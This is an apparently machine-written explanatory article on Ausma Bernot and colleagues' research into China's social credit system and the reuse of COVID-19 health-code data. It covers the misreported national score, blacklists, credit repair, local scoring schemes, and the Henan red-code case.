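# Ausma Bernot and colleagues on China's social credit system and data-driven governance

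## The authors, their joint work and the misreported national score

Ausma Bernot is a criminologist at Griffith University in Australia who studies surveillance and the governance of technology. Since 2021 she and several co-authors have written about how the Chinese state governs by collecting data, combining it across agencies, and using it to deliver services and watch people. Much of this work covers China's social credit system, a set of state programmes that record whether people, companies and other bodies obey laws and meet obligations, publish some of the records, and attach rewards or penalties. The system has no single national score, although many people outside China believe it gives every citizen a computer-generated score that changes with each purchase or remark.

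Bernot's two main co-authors are Alexander Trauth-Goik and Susan (Sue) Trevaskes. Trauth-Goik, the social credit specialist of the three, wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Wollongong on how the Chinese state and Chinese citizens interpret social credit, and then took a postdoctoral post at the University of Vienna. Trevaskes, professor of Chinese studies at Griffith, had already written books on China's criminal courts, the policing of serious crime and death penalty reform when Bernot and Trauth-Goik, then doctoral candidates, first published with her in 2021. Bernot's thesis was on the conditions that allow surveillance in China to become total.

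Their joint publications, by date:

- **2021, *Surveillance & Society*.** Trauth-Goik and Bernotaite (2021), in *Decentralising Data Collection and Centralising Information in the People’s Republic of China*, study a 2015 package of administrative reforms that relied on big data. Bernotaite is Bernot's earlier surname.
- **August 2021, *The Conversation*.** The three authors warned general readers that pandemic monitoring could outlast the pandemic, in a piece that also ran as the University of Wollongong's *China’s ‘surveillance creep’*.
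- **September 2021, *Australian Journal of International Affairs*.** Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes (2021), in *Handling COVID-19 with big data in China*, make the same case for scholars.
- **2022, *China Story Yearbook*.** Bernot and Trevaskes (2022), in *Smart Governance, Smarter Surveillance*, describe the data platforms, apps and cameras that local authorities use to run services and monitor residents.
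- **2026, a Routledge handbook on research security.** Bernot and Trauth-Goik (2026), in *Unpacking Three Conflicts in the Practice of Social Science Research*, examine how scholars of China adapt their digital methods.
- **March 2026, *Journal of Contemporary China*.** Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Through The Fog*, give six first-person accounts of researching surveillance and censorship. Bernot and Trauth-Goik wrote two of them. The article went online a year before the printed issue.

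Social credit is seldom the main subject of these works. It does not appear in the abstract of either 2021 journal article. In the *Conversation* piece it is one example of a system that officials stretched during the pandemic, and in the yearbook chapter it takes up little more than a paragraph. Trauth-Goik has published on it directly without Bernot, writing about blacklists with the sociologist Chuncheng Liu and, alone, about how social credit overlaps with a national award for "civilised" cities. There is good reason to give social credit only a modest share, as a contributor to GLOBALCIT, a research network on citizenship, warned against using it as shorthand for everything the Chinese government does with new data technology.

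### What the system is and where it came from

Freundlich (2026), in *The social credit system China never had*, reports a working definition from the research of H. Christoph Steinhardt, a China scholar at the University of Vienna. Authorities collect information about behaviour and combine it under an identifier unique to each person, company or organisation. They then create public reputations, mainly by publishing lists, and finally punish those who break norms and reward those who keep them. None of these steps requires a score. A typical product is a blacklist of people who have refused to pay a court-ordered debt.

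The founding document is a "Planning Outline" that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2014. According to ChinaFile's *The Unprecedented Reach of China’s Surveillance State*, it provided for collecting the credit records of "members of society" to build a culture of sincerity, encouraging those who keep trust and constraining those who break it. It named four areas for this work: government affairs, commerce, social security and the courts. It did not define "trust", and its examples of bad conduct ranged from abuse of power to lying, cheating and benefiting oneself at other people's expense, so readers could imagine almost any behaviour being recorded.

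The idea predates the outline. In *Building a High-Trust Society* (2024), Peng, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the state has been carrying out, step by step, a plan it made in the early 2000s. Peng rejects the rival account that a commercial credit scheme gradually spread into other parts of life. On this reading, the moral ambition that alarmed foreign observers was part of the plan from the start, and was meant to remedy what Chinese officials saw as a crisis of trust.

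*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute on China, takes the Party's wish to govern with big data seriously but finds that the system's digitalisation was still lacking in places in 2020. "Digitalisation" covered anything from big-data analysis to digitising paper forms and uploading spreadsheets.

### How one score for everyone became the story

Early foreign accounts drew on real announcements. ChinaFile's *Why Are There No Credit Scores in China?* (May 2014) relayed a state media report that the national planning agency expected an electronic system to track every citizen's credit history by 2017. ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing’s Capacity for Control?* (2016) mentioned government credit scoring and data sharing between companies and the state in one sentence of its introduction to a discussion. Both topics were fair to raise,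 but a reader could easily take them for a single project.

Scholars made similar forecasts. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, described the 2014 outline as a plan to rate individuals, organisations and businesses by 2020, using data on their economic and social behaviour. *Constructing a Data-Driven Society*, a paper co-written by the media scholar Fan Liang, described a system on course to cover 1.4 billion citizens by 2020, with rewards and punishments based on credit scores. Liang once expected something close to a national score, but is also one of the six authors of the 2026 article that rejects it.

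The details of the misreported score came from confusion with Sesame Credit, a consumer credit model from the online marketplace Alibaba, which did experiment with judging people by what they bought. Its technology director, Li Yingyun, told the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that someone who played video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, while a frequent buyer of nappies was probably a parent and so more likely to be responsible. The BBC and *The New Yorker* repeated the remark. As Steinhardt explained to Freundlich, vague official plans were circulating at about the same time, and foreign reporters confused the company's shopping profiles with a state scoring system. Specialists also had trouble with Li's examples. The management scholar Ariane Ollier-Malaterre, lead author of the six-author article, used them as hypothetical cases in her own interviews in China and later learned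 that they were fictitious. She now suspects that Li may have felt pressure to tell journalists something before Alibaba had designed a complete pilot.

The story of a national score persisted after researchers had debunked it because newspapers were no longer reporting on the subject and had no occasion to correct the error. Steinhardt's team examined 660 reports on social credit in German, American, British and Australian media over ten years and found what they call "frame contraction". At first, some journalists wrote focused and occasionally nuanced pieces. As it became clear that the giant scoring system was not real, the subject lost its news value, coverage declined, and each article carried less information. Only passing references in opinion pieces remained, and these kept the original framing.

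This mechanism is plausible, but it comes from a team close to Bernot's circle. The European Research Council grant that funds Steinhardt's project also supports Trauth-Goik, so the media study and the 2026 article are not independent evidence. In the team's favour, its members did not begin as debunkers. *Understanding the Chinese social credit system*, their project description on the European Union's research database CORDIS, describes an unprecedented scheme that integrates data into a centralised platform. The old picture also appears outside the four countries the team sampled. In *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* ("China, where even the rubbish bins watch you"), Nesterenko (2026) told the audience of a Ukrainian television channel in September that a system working around the clock rates every citizen and deducts points for jaywalking and long hours of video games.

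Framing can also affect opinion inside China. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, ran a survey experiment there with 1,600 participants. They varied whether participants saw a Western or a Chinese framing of the system, and whether they were told that it monitors financial or social behaviour. Support was lower under the Western framing only among participants who were told that the system monitors social behaviour. This suggests that respondents objected less to record-keeping than to the state recording how they live. The experiment cannot show how the framing affects readers in Europe or America. Liang, a co-author, recounts in the six-author article that his colleagues dropped three questions about trust in the central government from the questionnaire after the survey firm and a government department objected to them.

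Chinese surveillance is nonetheless real. Steinhardt told Freundlich that the state has built a massive capacity to watch people, but he knows of no evidence that connects its surveillance systems to social credit in any significant way.

### The authors' own wording, 2021 to 2026

Bernot and her co-authors themselves once described social credit in terms of scores. In *China's 'surveillance creep'*, the three described a "notorious" system set up to rate the trustworthy and untrustworthy behaviour of individuals and businesses, in which good scores brought benefits such as cheaper transport. Bernot and Trevaskes went further in the yearbook, writing that each regional authority decides which behaviours raise or lower an individual's social credit score. They wrote that a good score might let a person book a hotel room without a deposit and that, in more extreme cases, a bad one might keep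 them off a train or plane.

In their 2026 article, the six authors say that foreign media "erroneously depicted" social credit as a high-tech, unitary scoring system aimed at every citizen, and that some early scholars repeated the mistake. They say later research revealed a "haphazard, fragmented, and oftentimes dysfunctional initiative" with more influence over businesses than over individuals.

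On a close reading, the earlier texts do not directly contradict this. The yearbook chapter attributes scores to regional authorities and describes the roll-out as fragmented and experimental, and China's high-tech governance as much less totalising than comparisons with Orwell or *Black Mirror* imply. Some Chinese cities did run points schemes, which is compatible with there being no national score. On the central question, Bernot and Trevaskes never said that a single score follows every citizen.

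The position has changed on three smaller points. First, Bernot and Trevaskes say a bad score triggers a travel ban, whereas the *Conversation* piece, published a few months earlier, more accurately says blacklisting does. Second, the yearbook chapter predicted that national standardisation would come soon, based on a draft that the planning agency published in July 2021. The authors read the draft as a proposal to apply scores to individuals and legal persons, but its title refers to a national list of punishment measures, and a government can standardise penalties without scoring anyone. Third, the earlier texts focus on the lives of individuals, while the 2026 article puts businesses first.

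So the change is mostly a sharper distinction between local and national schemes, plus an unannounced correction of detail. Calling it Bernot's personal change of mind would overstate it, because the 2026 passage has six authors, Trevaskes not among them, and they base it on other scholars' empirical work. They cite news reports and one early paper on India and China as examples of the error, but none of Bernot's own texts.

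Trauth-Goik's separate research probably contributed to it. In 2021 Trauth-Goik and Bernotaite argued that big data was streamlining a fragmented bureaucracy. In a January 2024 lecture, *Civilized Cities or Social Credit?*, Trauth-Goik (2024) stressed the fragmentation that remained: poor coordination between departments and regions, confusion over what central orders meant, and local governments that mixed up the aims of two programmes. He drew partly on thirty video interviews with residents of twenty cities.

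### Why the evidence is hard to gather

Trauth-Goik's contribution to the six-author article explains how he found people in mainland China to interview while he was abroad. In 2019 he joined Italki, a language-exchange platform, and over several years he held more than 300 conversations in Mandarin and got to know around fifty people across the mainland. When the pandemic closed the borders and ended his plans for fieldwork, these contacts became a pool of possible interviewees. They were more geographically spread than the participants in earlier qualitative studies, which had relied heavily on residents of Beijing and Shanghai. However, people who choose to chat with foreigners online are unlikely to be typical.

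Trauth-Goik then had to pick a channel that would not expose his interviewees. WeChat, the dominant messaging app, was the most convenient, but it filters messages by keyword and scans images and documents. A member of another research team had lost their account after submitting a draft question about COVID-19 and Italian migration. Italki's own video tool belonged to a Hong Kong company with mainland Chinese investment. He chose Skype, used Italki's tool only when an interviewee had no Skype, and avoided WeChat. He discovered afterwards that Skype's former Chinese partner had monitored and censored users' messages, although by the time of his interviews Skype encrypted calls and sent them directly to Microsoft.

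Even on a safe line, interviewees may be uninformed or guarded. Ollier-Malaterre played one interviewee a recording from a high-speed train, which warned passengers that misconduct would go into their social credit file. "Maybe they're bluffing," the interviewee said. Ollier-Malaterre later came to think that the warning may have referred only to the railway's own list of barred passengers, with no wider consequences. Liang found local governments unwilling to discuss social credit with him, so he worked from the policy documents on their websites. These documents record what officials announced and are a weaker guide to what they did.

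Bernot's own account in the article covers a decade of research with Chinese LGBTQIA+ groups, beginning with a student society she co-founded in Ningbo in 2014. In 2016, on the evening before the group brought together trans activists from across the country, police contacted a volunteer to ask about the event, and the organisers moved it. In 2018 officers visited a partner organisation and banned the release of a follow-up report. The account is first-hand evidence of how the police watch activists, but it has no bearing on social credit records.

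## How records, local schemes and blacklists work

In *Rule of Trust*, a legal study of the social credit system's early years, Chen, Lin and Liu (2018) divide the system's operation into four steps: gathering records, sharing them between agencies, labelling people and companies, and punishing or rewarding them. Bernot's joint publications contain little about how these steps work and almost nothing about company records, so the detail in this section comes mainly from other researchers, lawyers and Chinese official texts.

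### Gathering and sharing records

Each record is linked to an 18-digit number, either a citizen's identity card number or a company's code. The state created the company code by merging the separate numbers that companies had for registration, tax and permits. Courts, tax offices, police and other agencies file records under these numbers as part of their ordinary work. The records include licences, administrative penalties, failures to obey a court judgment and traffic offences.

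Not everyone has such a record. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law whom Chen and colleagues quote, wrote in 2018 that people were unlikely to be in the database unless they ran or represented a company, had taken out a loan or credit card, had broken the law or had defaulted on a court judgment. That still included a great many adults, since having a credit card was enough.

Mistakes can begin with the codes used to identify organizations. The Chinese government's *Action Plan for Building the Social Credit System, 2024–2025* told agencies to fix cases in which one organization had several codes or several organizations shared one. A fine filed under the wrong code would count against the wrong company.

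Agencies then upload their records to the National Credit Information Sharing Platform, which opened in October 2015. By 2017, the platform held more than 10.7 billion records, and 37 ministries and commissions were using it to share data with local governments. Some of this material, including blacklists, appears on a public website, Credit China. The central bank and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, lead a regular meeting of more than 30 state and Party bodies to coordinate the work.

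Despite these numbers, sharing data has been difficult. Trauth-Goik and Sel (2022), in *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*, note that the State Council itself had complained of poor coordination between the agencies responsible for different parts of the system. Technology companies were also resisting pressure from the central bank to pass users' data to state-backed credit-scoring firms, because they had little to gain. Ten years after the founding outline, the action plan for 2024–2025 still set the goal of a network covering every region and every type of record.

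The central bank runs a separate database of personal borrowing, similar to the credit files that lenders use in other countries. Its rules can differ from those for blacklists. In a notice on one-time credit repair, the bank promised to hide overdue personal debts dating from 2020 to 2025, up to 10,000 yuan, if the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply.

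### Lists and joint punishment

Courts, tax offices, customs and environmental authorities, among others, each keep a blacklist of serious breaches in their field. There are also redlists, which reward good conduct but have no common standard. One covers taxpayers with an "A" rating. Shaanxi province drew up another for young people and offered them prize money for things such as helping out in their neighbourhood. Redlisted companies can expect quicker paperwork and fewer inspections.

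None of this requires sophisticated technology. Chen and colleagues found that the 2018 system did not use artificial intelligence, real-time data or automated decisions. In a paper for the 2021 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Severin Engelmann and colleagues collected blacklist and redlist records and also found no advanced technical features in them.

The system's labels are a bigger problem than its technology. Chen and colleagues argue that "breaking trust" is too vague for people to know in advance what it covers. The 2014 outline counted spreading rumours online as breaking trust. Henan province applied the label to people who passed the national entrance exam but turned down a university place, which may not be illegal.

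Under joint punishment, agencies sign memorandums in which each agrees to use its own powers against people whom another agency has blacklisted. Agencies had signed 38 memorandums by November 2018, though a few were about rewards. The memorandum on people who disobey court judgments had 44 signatories, including Party departments and the national railway company. The leadership's slogan for the policy was "trust-breaking here, restrictions everywhere".

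Chen and colleagues accept that extra penalties may help a weak enforcement system get people to obey the law. They object that these penalties can be unrelated to the original offence and come on top of those the law already prescribes. For instance, a blacklisted person may be unable to qualify as a doctor or social worker, whatever the offence was.

### From unpaid debt to credit repair

If a man loses a lawsuit over a loan and ignores the order to repay it, the court puts him on its list of defaulters under a regulation that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2013. His name goes into a public database, and the court passes it to government departments, financial regulators, banks, trade associations and, if he is a government official, his employer. Some courts also show defaulters' names and photographs in newspapers or on street screens. Others have arranged for telephone companies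 to play a special ringtone, so that anyone who calls a defaulter learns that he is on the blacklist.

Other agencies then apply their own penalties. A blacklisted person may not fly, travel in the better classes of train, buy property or a car, or book a highly rated hotel. They also may not join the civil service, take senior company posts, or send their children to the more expensive private schools.

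By the end of 2017 the courts had blacklisted 9.59 million people. The Supreme People's Court reported in early 2018 that more than 2.2 million had paid or reached a settlement, and presented this as a success for the blacklist. The figure does not show how many would have paid anyway.

The procedure can also affect people who don't know there is a case against them. TechNode (2018) described a woman named Wei who faced restrictions on air and high-speed rail tickets. Her former husband had sued her over visits to their son, and she had not known about the case.

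Once the man has paid, he can seek credit repair. The NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Repair*, in force since 1 April 2026, give this right to anyone who has corrected the breach and met the obligation, unless a law or central policy document rules it out. Under the measures, Credit China takes down the repaired record, the national platform stops sharing it with regulators, local governments and private credit services, and agencies lift the penalties attached to it.

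By then his friends and relatives may have acted on the listing themselves. Trauth-Goik and Liu (2022), in *Black or Fifty Shades of Grey?*, call this "relational punishment", meaning the state enlists a person's social circle to punish them. They traced the history of blacklisting, interviewed 30 people and ran a national survey, and found that state publicity encourages people to shun anyone on a blacklist. Trauth-Goik and Sel add that people have cut off blacklisted acquaintances, ended financial dealings with them or pressed them to repay. *Social Control in the Digital Transformation of Society*, an interview study of the debtor blacklist, examines the same shaming through the insult *lao lai*, roughly "deadbeat".

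But the state cannot dictate what people think of someone they know. Trauth-Goik and Liu found that people commonly considered the circumstances and their relationship with the blacklisted person, and judged that person's character for themselves. If so, the label should do most damage among strangers, such as a prospective business partner, who know nothing else about the person.

### From a company's fine to credit repair

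Suppose inspectors catch a food producer selling contaminated goods and fine it. The fine is the first record, and the inspectors' agency files it under the company's code.

A fine and a blacklisting are separate decisions. Lexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026) summarises the market regulator's latest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Under these rules, the enforcement authority must first impose a relatively severe penalty, and the authority responsible for credit supervision then considers whether to blacklist the offender.

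When a company goes on a blacklist, its legal representative and the staff directly responsible go on it too, according to Chen and colleagues. The company then faces stricter and more frequent inspections. Agencies can refuse it permits, subsidies and government loans, and exclude it from public contracts. From January 2027, the NDRC's *Interim Measures for Credit Management in Tendering and Bidding* will set separate credit rules for these contracts. The rules cover bidders, the bodies that invite bids and the experts who judge the bids.

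The bidding rules provide for credit evaluations as well as records. They cite a broader State Council document, the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, which the government published in March 2026. Companies are therefore much closer than citizens to the kind of national rating that foreign reports described.

The food producer can later apply for repair on the same terms as the debtor, since the 2026 measures give this right to both individuals and companies. The law firm CMS, however, treats repair as part of a distinct "Corporate Social Credit System" in *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025). The measures also require agencies to update credit evaluations after a repair. Without this update, a company could still have a bad rating after its bad record was removed.

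### City schemes and civilised cities

Some cities did give individuals point scores. Bernot and Trevaskes describe provincial and city initiatives that sometimes overlapped, some of them involving internet businesses. These could take account of debts, criminal and administrative penalties, and charitable giving. The authors call the result "light behavioural engineering" because it attaches clear penalties to conduct that officials consider untrustworthy.

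The schemes differed a good deal. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each resident a score of up to 1,000 points and deducted points for conduct such as traffic violations. People with low scores faced extra paperwork when dealing with the government, while those with high scores got preferential treatment. Shanghai offered a voluntary app that rated users "very good", "good" or "bad". In 2018, Xiamen and Fuzhou, in Fujian province, introduced scores calculated by an algorithm. Digital Asia Hub's *All Carrots and No Sticks* (2019) found that these two cities offered rewards without penalties, and that only a handful of Chinese cities had personal scores.

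Trauth-Goik and Sel report that local scoring schemes were downgraded after critics attacked them for severe and illegal punishments. By late 2022 participation was voluntary in most districts, except for people in certain jobs such as government service, and few residents reportedly took part. Bernot and Trevaskes wrote about regional scores in the present tense when many of these schemes were already losing importance or had little to begin with.

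Social credit also overlapped with other programmes. In the research behind his lecture on civilised cities, published in 2023, Trauth-Goik compared it with the National Civilized Cities Award, for which cities compete by showing good public order and conduct. He used a government manual for assessing cities, the two programmes' websites and his interviews with residents. He found three kinds of overlap:

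- **Measurement.** Officials used some of the same criteria and indices to judge progress in both programmes.
- **Conduct.** Both programmes promoted similar virtues and asked for similar behaviour from individuals.
- **Data.** The systems behind the two programmes shared information.

Higher authorities occasionally reprimanded local officials for confusing the two, and residents were confused too. Thirty interviews cannot show how common the confusion was, but the manual is good evidence that it began in the design of the programmes.

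### What officials may now record and punish

Since 2020 the central government has tried to restrain local officials by specifying what they may record and how they may punish. In guidance that year on penalties for untrustworthiness, the State Council told agencies to keep records, compile blacklists and impose penalties only in accordance with the law. The NDRC then issued a catalogue of permitted records and a list of permitted penalties. MERICS concluded in 2021 that the system's main purpose had become enforcing existing laws and regulations.

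The July 2021 draft was an early version of the penalty list. Bernot and Trevaskes took it for a plan to score people using eleven types of information, but types of information belong in the other document, the catalogue. According to the NDRC's notes to the 2022 draft, the penalty list is meant to define the kinds of penalty and who they apply to. The notes set out 14 measures, such as barring someone from an industry or restricting their spending.

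The wording may have changed between 2021 and 2022, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, which analyses draft versions of both documents, describes them as directories of data and penalties that extend existing law. The 2025 catalogue includes "credit evaluation results" among the things that agencies may record. This entry only allows agencies to file evaluations that someone has already made, but an earlier version could easily look like a plan to score everyone, which probably explains the mistake.

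The current versions of the catalogue and list date from spring 2026. GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reported in April that the new catalogue had 13 categories of record and the new list had 14 penalties. The NDRC and the central bank had issued the previous versions in March 2025 to last two years, so the government replaced them about a year early. The totals were the same in the 2025 versions, whose official notes explain the categories and penalties.

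According to the NDRC's notes to the 2025 catalogue, the records range from court judgments and blacklist entries to professional qualifications, honours and intellectual property. Public bodies may not add anything else unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows it. The notes to the 2025 penalty list contain the same exception and divide the penalties into three classes:

| Class | Who acts | Examples |
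|---|---|---|
| Measures that reduce rights or add duties | Public bodies | Bans from an industry or post; limits on spending, leaving the country or schooling |
| Administrative measures | Public bodies | No access to publicly funded projects, awards or preferential policies; closer supervision |
| Voluntary measures | Other organisations | Including the breach in a commercial credit report |

The NDRC holds that the second class takes away no rights, though a company that depends on public funding might disagree. The exception for central policy documents is wide, because it allows the Party leadership and the cabinet to add records or penalties without going through the legislature. The rules partly address Chen and colleagues' complaint about vagueness, since a province can no longer simply invent a breach of trust, but they do less to ensure that only the law can create one.

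Regions can still differ. Ningxia's supplementary catalogue (2025) adds 47 items to the national one. Heilongjiang's supplementary penalty list (2025) lets officials summon people for a reprimand or mark down their bids for public contracts, though it includes a warning against extending social credit too far. Cities are legislating too. Chaoyang's social credit regulation, which Liaoning province approved in July 2026, defines social credit as how far people and organisations act in good faith and meet their legal and contractual duties.

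In March 2025, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines that are the broadest recent statement of social credit policy. They call social credit a basic institution of the market economy and seek uniform rules for every kind of entity, starting with government departments. Under the guidelines, a department that fails to honor a public contract or a deal with an investor should have the breach recorded and lose eligibility for certain funds and awards.

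In November 2022 the government released a draft of a national law meant to unify the system. Trauth-Goik and Sel criticised the draft because much of it repeated existing laws, and because it defined untrustworthiness as conduct that state organs had found "not complying with integrity" without defining integrity. One article allowed private organisations and individuals to restrict people with poor credit, yet the draft did not address the harm that public shaming can do. They also considered separate laws for each field, which would be clearer but would abandon the attempt to unify the system.

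The action plan for 2024–2025 called for faster progress on the social credit law, but the law still appears to be a draft. The repair measures of November 2025 are based on central policy documents, and the bidding rules of July 2026 cite the law on tendering and a State Council plan. Neither the measures nor the rules name a social credit law as a basis. Trauth-Goik and Sel suggest that officials may be in no hurry partly because a loosely defined system is easier to adapt to new uses in a crisis.

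## How pandemic data came to serve other purposes

The COVID-19 pandemic was a crisis of this kind, and officials soon made pandemic offences punishable through social credit. Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes treat this as one example of a wider change. Their 2021 journal article is behind a paywall, but they set out its argument in the abstract and in their *Conversation* piece.

Bernot, Trauth-Goik and Trevaskes write that before 2020 the state had already installed data systems across the country, most of them serving a single field such as security, industry or government administration. To fight the virus, it merged several of these systems, and the combination went beyond their original purposes. Bernot and colleagues say the State Council planned to keep some of this new capacity and build it into national surveillance, and they expected tighter monitoring of citizens in the long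 term.

Bernot and colleagues use two terms for this. A "surveillant assemblage" is a combination of surveillance tools, such as phone location records, hospital tests and checkpoint scans that together produce one risk rating. They define "function creep" in two slightly different ways. In their abstract, it means that a technology stays in use after it has achieved its purpose. In the *Conversation* piece, it means using a system for aims beyond the original one. If officials used a health code to stop a protester during an outbreak, only the second definition would apply.

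Bernot and the sociologist Marcella Siqueira Cassiano gave fuller evidence in *China's COVID-19 pandemic response* (2021), which analysed 109 documents that the State Council and the National Health Commission issued between December 2019 and September 2020. They found that the government had merged three systems. Neighbourhood grids tied health information to home addresses, an online government programme called Internet+ pooled data on infections and travel, and health codes turned the results into limits on each person's movements. A notice of 5 February 2020 required public and private organisations, including the big technology companies, to contribute data. These documents are good evidence of what the central government ordered, but local officials did not always carry out those orders.

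Trauth-Goik and Bernot describe a similar arrangement in their 2021 article on the 2015 reforms, known as *fang guan fu* ("decentralise, manage, and service"), and consider it a key part of how the Party-state regulates. Many local points collect data, while access to it is centralised for both officials and the public. With health codes, local collection came quickly but centralisation lagged.

### One person's health code

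In early February 2020, Hangzhou's government asked Alibaba for a program to help employees return to work, and the company had a health code running within four days. Tencent launched one in Shenzhen at about the same time. In *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, Cong used official documents, news reports and users' accounts to reconstruct how the codes worked.

A worker returning to Hangzhou opened the health code inside Alipay, Alibaba's payment app. She entered her name, identity card number, home address, health record and travel over the previous 14 days. According to the *Conversation* piece, users also uploaded their temperature, any symptoms and a selfie to confirm their identity.

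The program combined her answers with data from hospitals, public transport and phone companies. National standards published that April listed further sources, including fever clinics, border control and the risk level of places where her phone had been. TechNode's *Beijing taps telecoms data in search of Covid-19* (2020) reported that Alibaba and Tencent denied rumours that the tracking effort in Beijing also used their mobile payment data.

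Bernot and her two co-authors write that provinces collated the data and sent it to one national platform, which analysed each person's risk. Cong, however, found that cities and provinces used their own data sources and methods of assessing risk, so a traveller often needed a new code in the next province. From 18 March 2020 a national platform offered three ways for provinces to recognise each other's codes, but progress was slow, which the head of Hangzhou's data agency blamed on local governments' unwillingness to share data. TechNode explained in *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) that the standards would get provinces to collect the same data, and thought a single database of all citizens' health information was unlikely. The account by Bernot and her co-authors therefore fits the plan for the system better than its early operation.

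The worker then received a colour. Green let her move freely, yellow (orange in the paper) meant seven days of quarantine, and red meant fourteen. She had to report her health every day during quarantine before the code would turn green again. She showed or scanned her code to take the metro, enter a restaurant or get into her own housing compound, and the scans recorded where she had been. No law specifically required her to have a code, but she could do very little without one.

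People soon reported mistakes. Some suspected that their codes stayed red because they came from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, and others saw their codes turn red for a single day. Sixth Tone's *How COVID-19 Exposed the Little Troubles With China's Big Data Push* described people who had not been to Hubei for a long time but whom the algorithm had placed there within the past two weeks. In *Red, Yellow, Green*, Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen (2023) studied green codes that unexpectedly turned yellow in Shenzhen and Changsha. They found that both residents and the staff running the system had to find ways around it.

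A code's colour was difficult to contest. As Cong points out, the code estimated how likely a person was to have met someone infected, and nobody could show that the estimate was wrong without the data and the formula. The rules were still obscure two years later. In January 2022, Deccan Herald's *In China, Covid-era controls may outlast the virus* cited a state-run news outlet that had looked up each province's criteria for turning a green code yellow and could not find a clear answer for most provinces.

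### Proposals and actual uses

The earliest example of reuse that Bernot and colleagues give comes from Guangxi, in southern China, where in March 2020 a Party member suggested using pandemic surveillance to search for people the authorities had been unable to find. Bernot and colleagues report this only as a suggestion. *Deccan Herald* carried what appears to be the same case, and reported that a judge had noticed that neighbourhood workers' records of residents were more thorough than the census. With the workers' help, the court delivered 18 summonses. So the reuse did happen on a small scale, but it depended more on local workers than on big data.

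In May 2020, Hangzhou proposed a far more ambitious plan to replace the three colours with a graded scale that would rank people, organisations and neighbourhoods by health. Privacy International's *Hangzhou considers expansion options for coronavirus surveillance app* listed sleep, daily steps, smoking and drinking among the factors in a proposed personal score of up to 100. After heavy criticism, the city said the plan was only a design idea.

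Some less intrusive changes went ahead. Hangzhou had already linked the code to residents' electronic health and social security cards in February 2020. From July 2020, people in Shanghai could use their codes as health insurance cards and link them to bank accounts for payments.

The central government encouraged this kind of extension. In an instruction of 5 March 2020, cited by Cong, ministries urged that community epidemic-control software be developed further so that it could serve local governance and public services after the pandemic. This is good evidence for Bernot and colleagues' claim that the state meant to keep some of what it had built. However, the instruction also required officials to ask residents for consent again before using their data for another purpose.

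Bernot and colleagues also mention a December 2020 leak in Beijing, in which hackers published celebrities' identity selfies and COVID test data. The leak is evidence of poor security and has little to do with function creep by the state.

The social credit penalties did take effect, according to two academics in the Netherlands cited in the *Conversation* piece. Officials punished people for breaking quarantine and for selling fake or overpriced medical supplies, and offenders could be blacklisted. But officials were extending an existing system of punishment to cover the pandemic, the reverse of using pandemic data for other purposes. The piece gives no example of health code data entering a social credit record.

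Clearer examples emerged after the authors published. By January 2022, according to *Deccan Herald*, officials had tracked down some fugitives through their health codes, while others had surrendered because life without the app was so difficult. Xie Yang, a human rights lawyer, said his code turned red at the airport when he set out to visit a dissident's mother, although his home city had no cases and he had not left it for weeks. He accused the authorities of tampering with it. City officials did not respond to questions about his claim.

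### The red codes in Henan

In 2022, officials in Henan province were caught using health codes in the way Xie had described. Several small rural banks there had stopped withdrawals in April, and depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Their health codes turned red. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes people whose codes changed when they scanned the QR code at a Zhengzhou station exit. Sixth Tone put the number of depositors affected at 1,317, of whom 446 were in Zhengzhou and the rest were elsewhere.

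Officials could misuse health codes without a sophisticated algorithm. Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes* explains that local governments ran their own code systems, so an official with someone's identity card or phone number might be able to change the colour of that person's code.

Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported that the city's anti-corruption authority punished five officials in June. According to the authority's statement, quoted by Asia Financial, two of them "decided without authorisation" to change the codes and the other three acted on their orders. The more senior of the two, Feng Xianbin, lost his Party title and his post, and his deputy was demoted. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* noted that legal experts were still asking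 who was liable for the invasion of privacy. Depositors were still getting red codes in July.

The Henan case is clearly function creep by the definition in the *Conversation* piece, and the authorities' own findings confirm it. The case gives less support to the piece's forecast that the State Council would extend monitoring as a matter of policy, because the State Council repeated afterwards that health codes were only for pandemic control. However, the claim that two city officials acted alone comes from the city's own disciplinary body, which had an interest in keeping blame away from higher officials.

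### Public support and how to measure it

Bernot and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the codes were popular. They cited studies in which people approved of the data collection because it had contained the virus, and one that found it had strengthened the Party's legitimacy. Many people also thought Western criticism was hypocritical. When South Australia introduced its own QR codes, one Chinese social media user joked that foreigners called China's version an invasion of privacy and Australia's a "fantastic new tool".

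Bernot and Cassiano cite a survey of 19,816 people in China, who reported being more satisfied with government than before the pandemic. They were most satisfied with the national government and less so with each level below it. The question was about government performance in general, so someone could approve of that and still dislike the health code.

Qi Chen of the University of Nottingham gives a more specific explanation of the early support in *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance* (2024), which analyses 9,533 posts on the social media platform Weibo from three weeks in early 2020. Private guards and property managers were then turning tenants and migrant workers away from their own homes. Hangzhou promised that nobody could refuse a person with a green code, and migrants who needed to get to work saw mass surveillance as the lesser evil. Many were soon disappointed, because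 guards kept demanding other certificates and letters.

Censorship makes all this evidence hard to interpret. Chen collected Weibo posts in August 2021, so the sample excludes any that censors had already removed. Chen accepts that censorship is a problem for such studies, but cites research suggesting that people who experience it are more likely to speak out. Surveys have a similar weakness. Respondents may be cautious, and officials can have questions removed, as Liang found in the social credit experiment.

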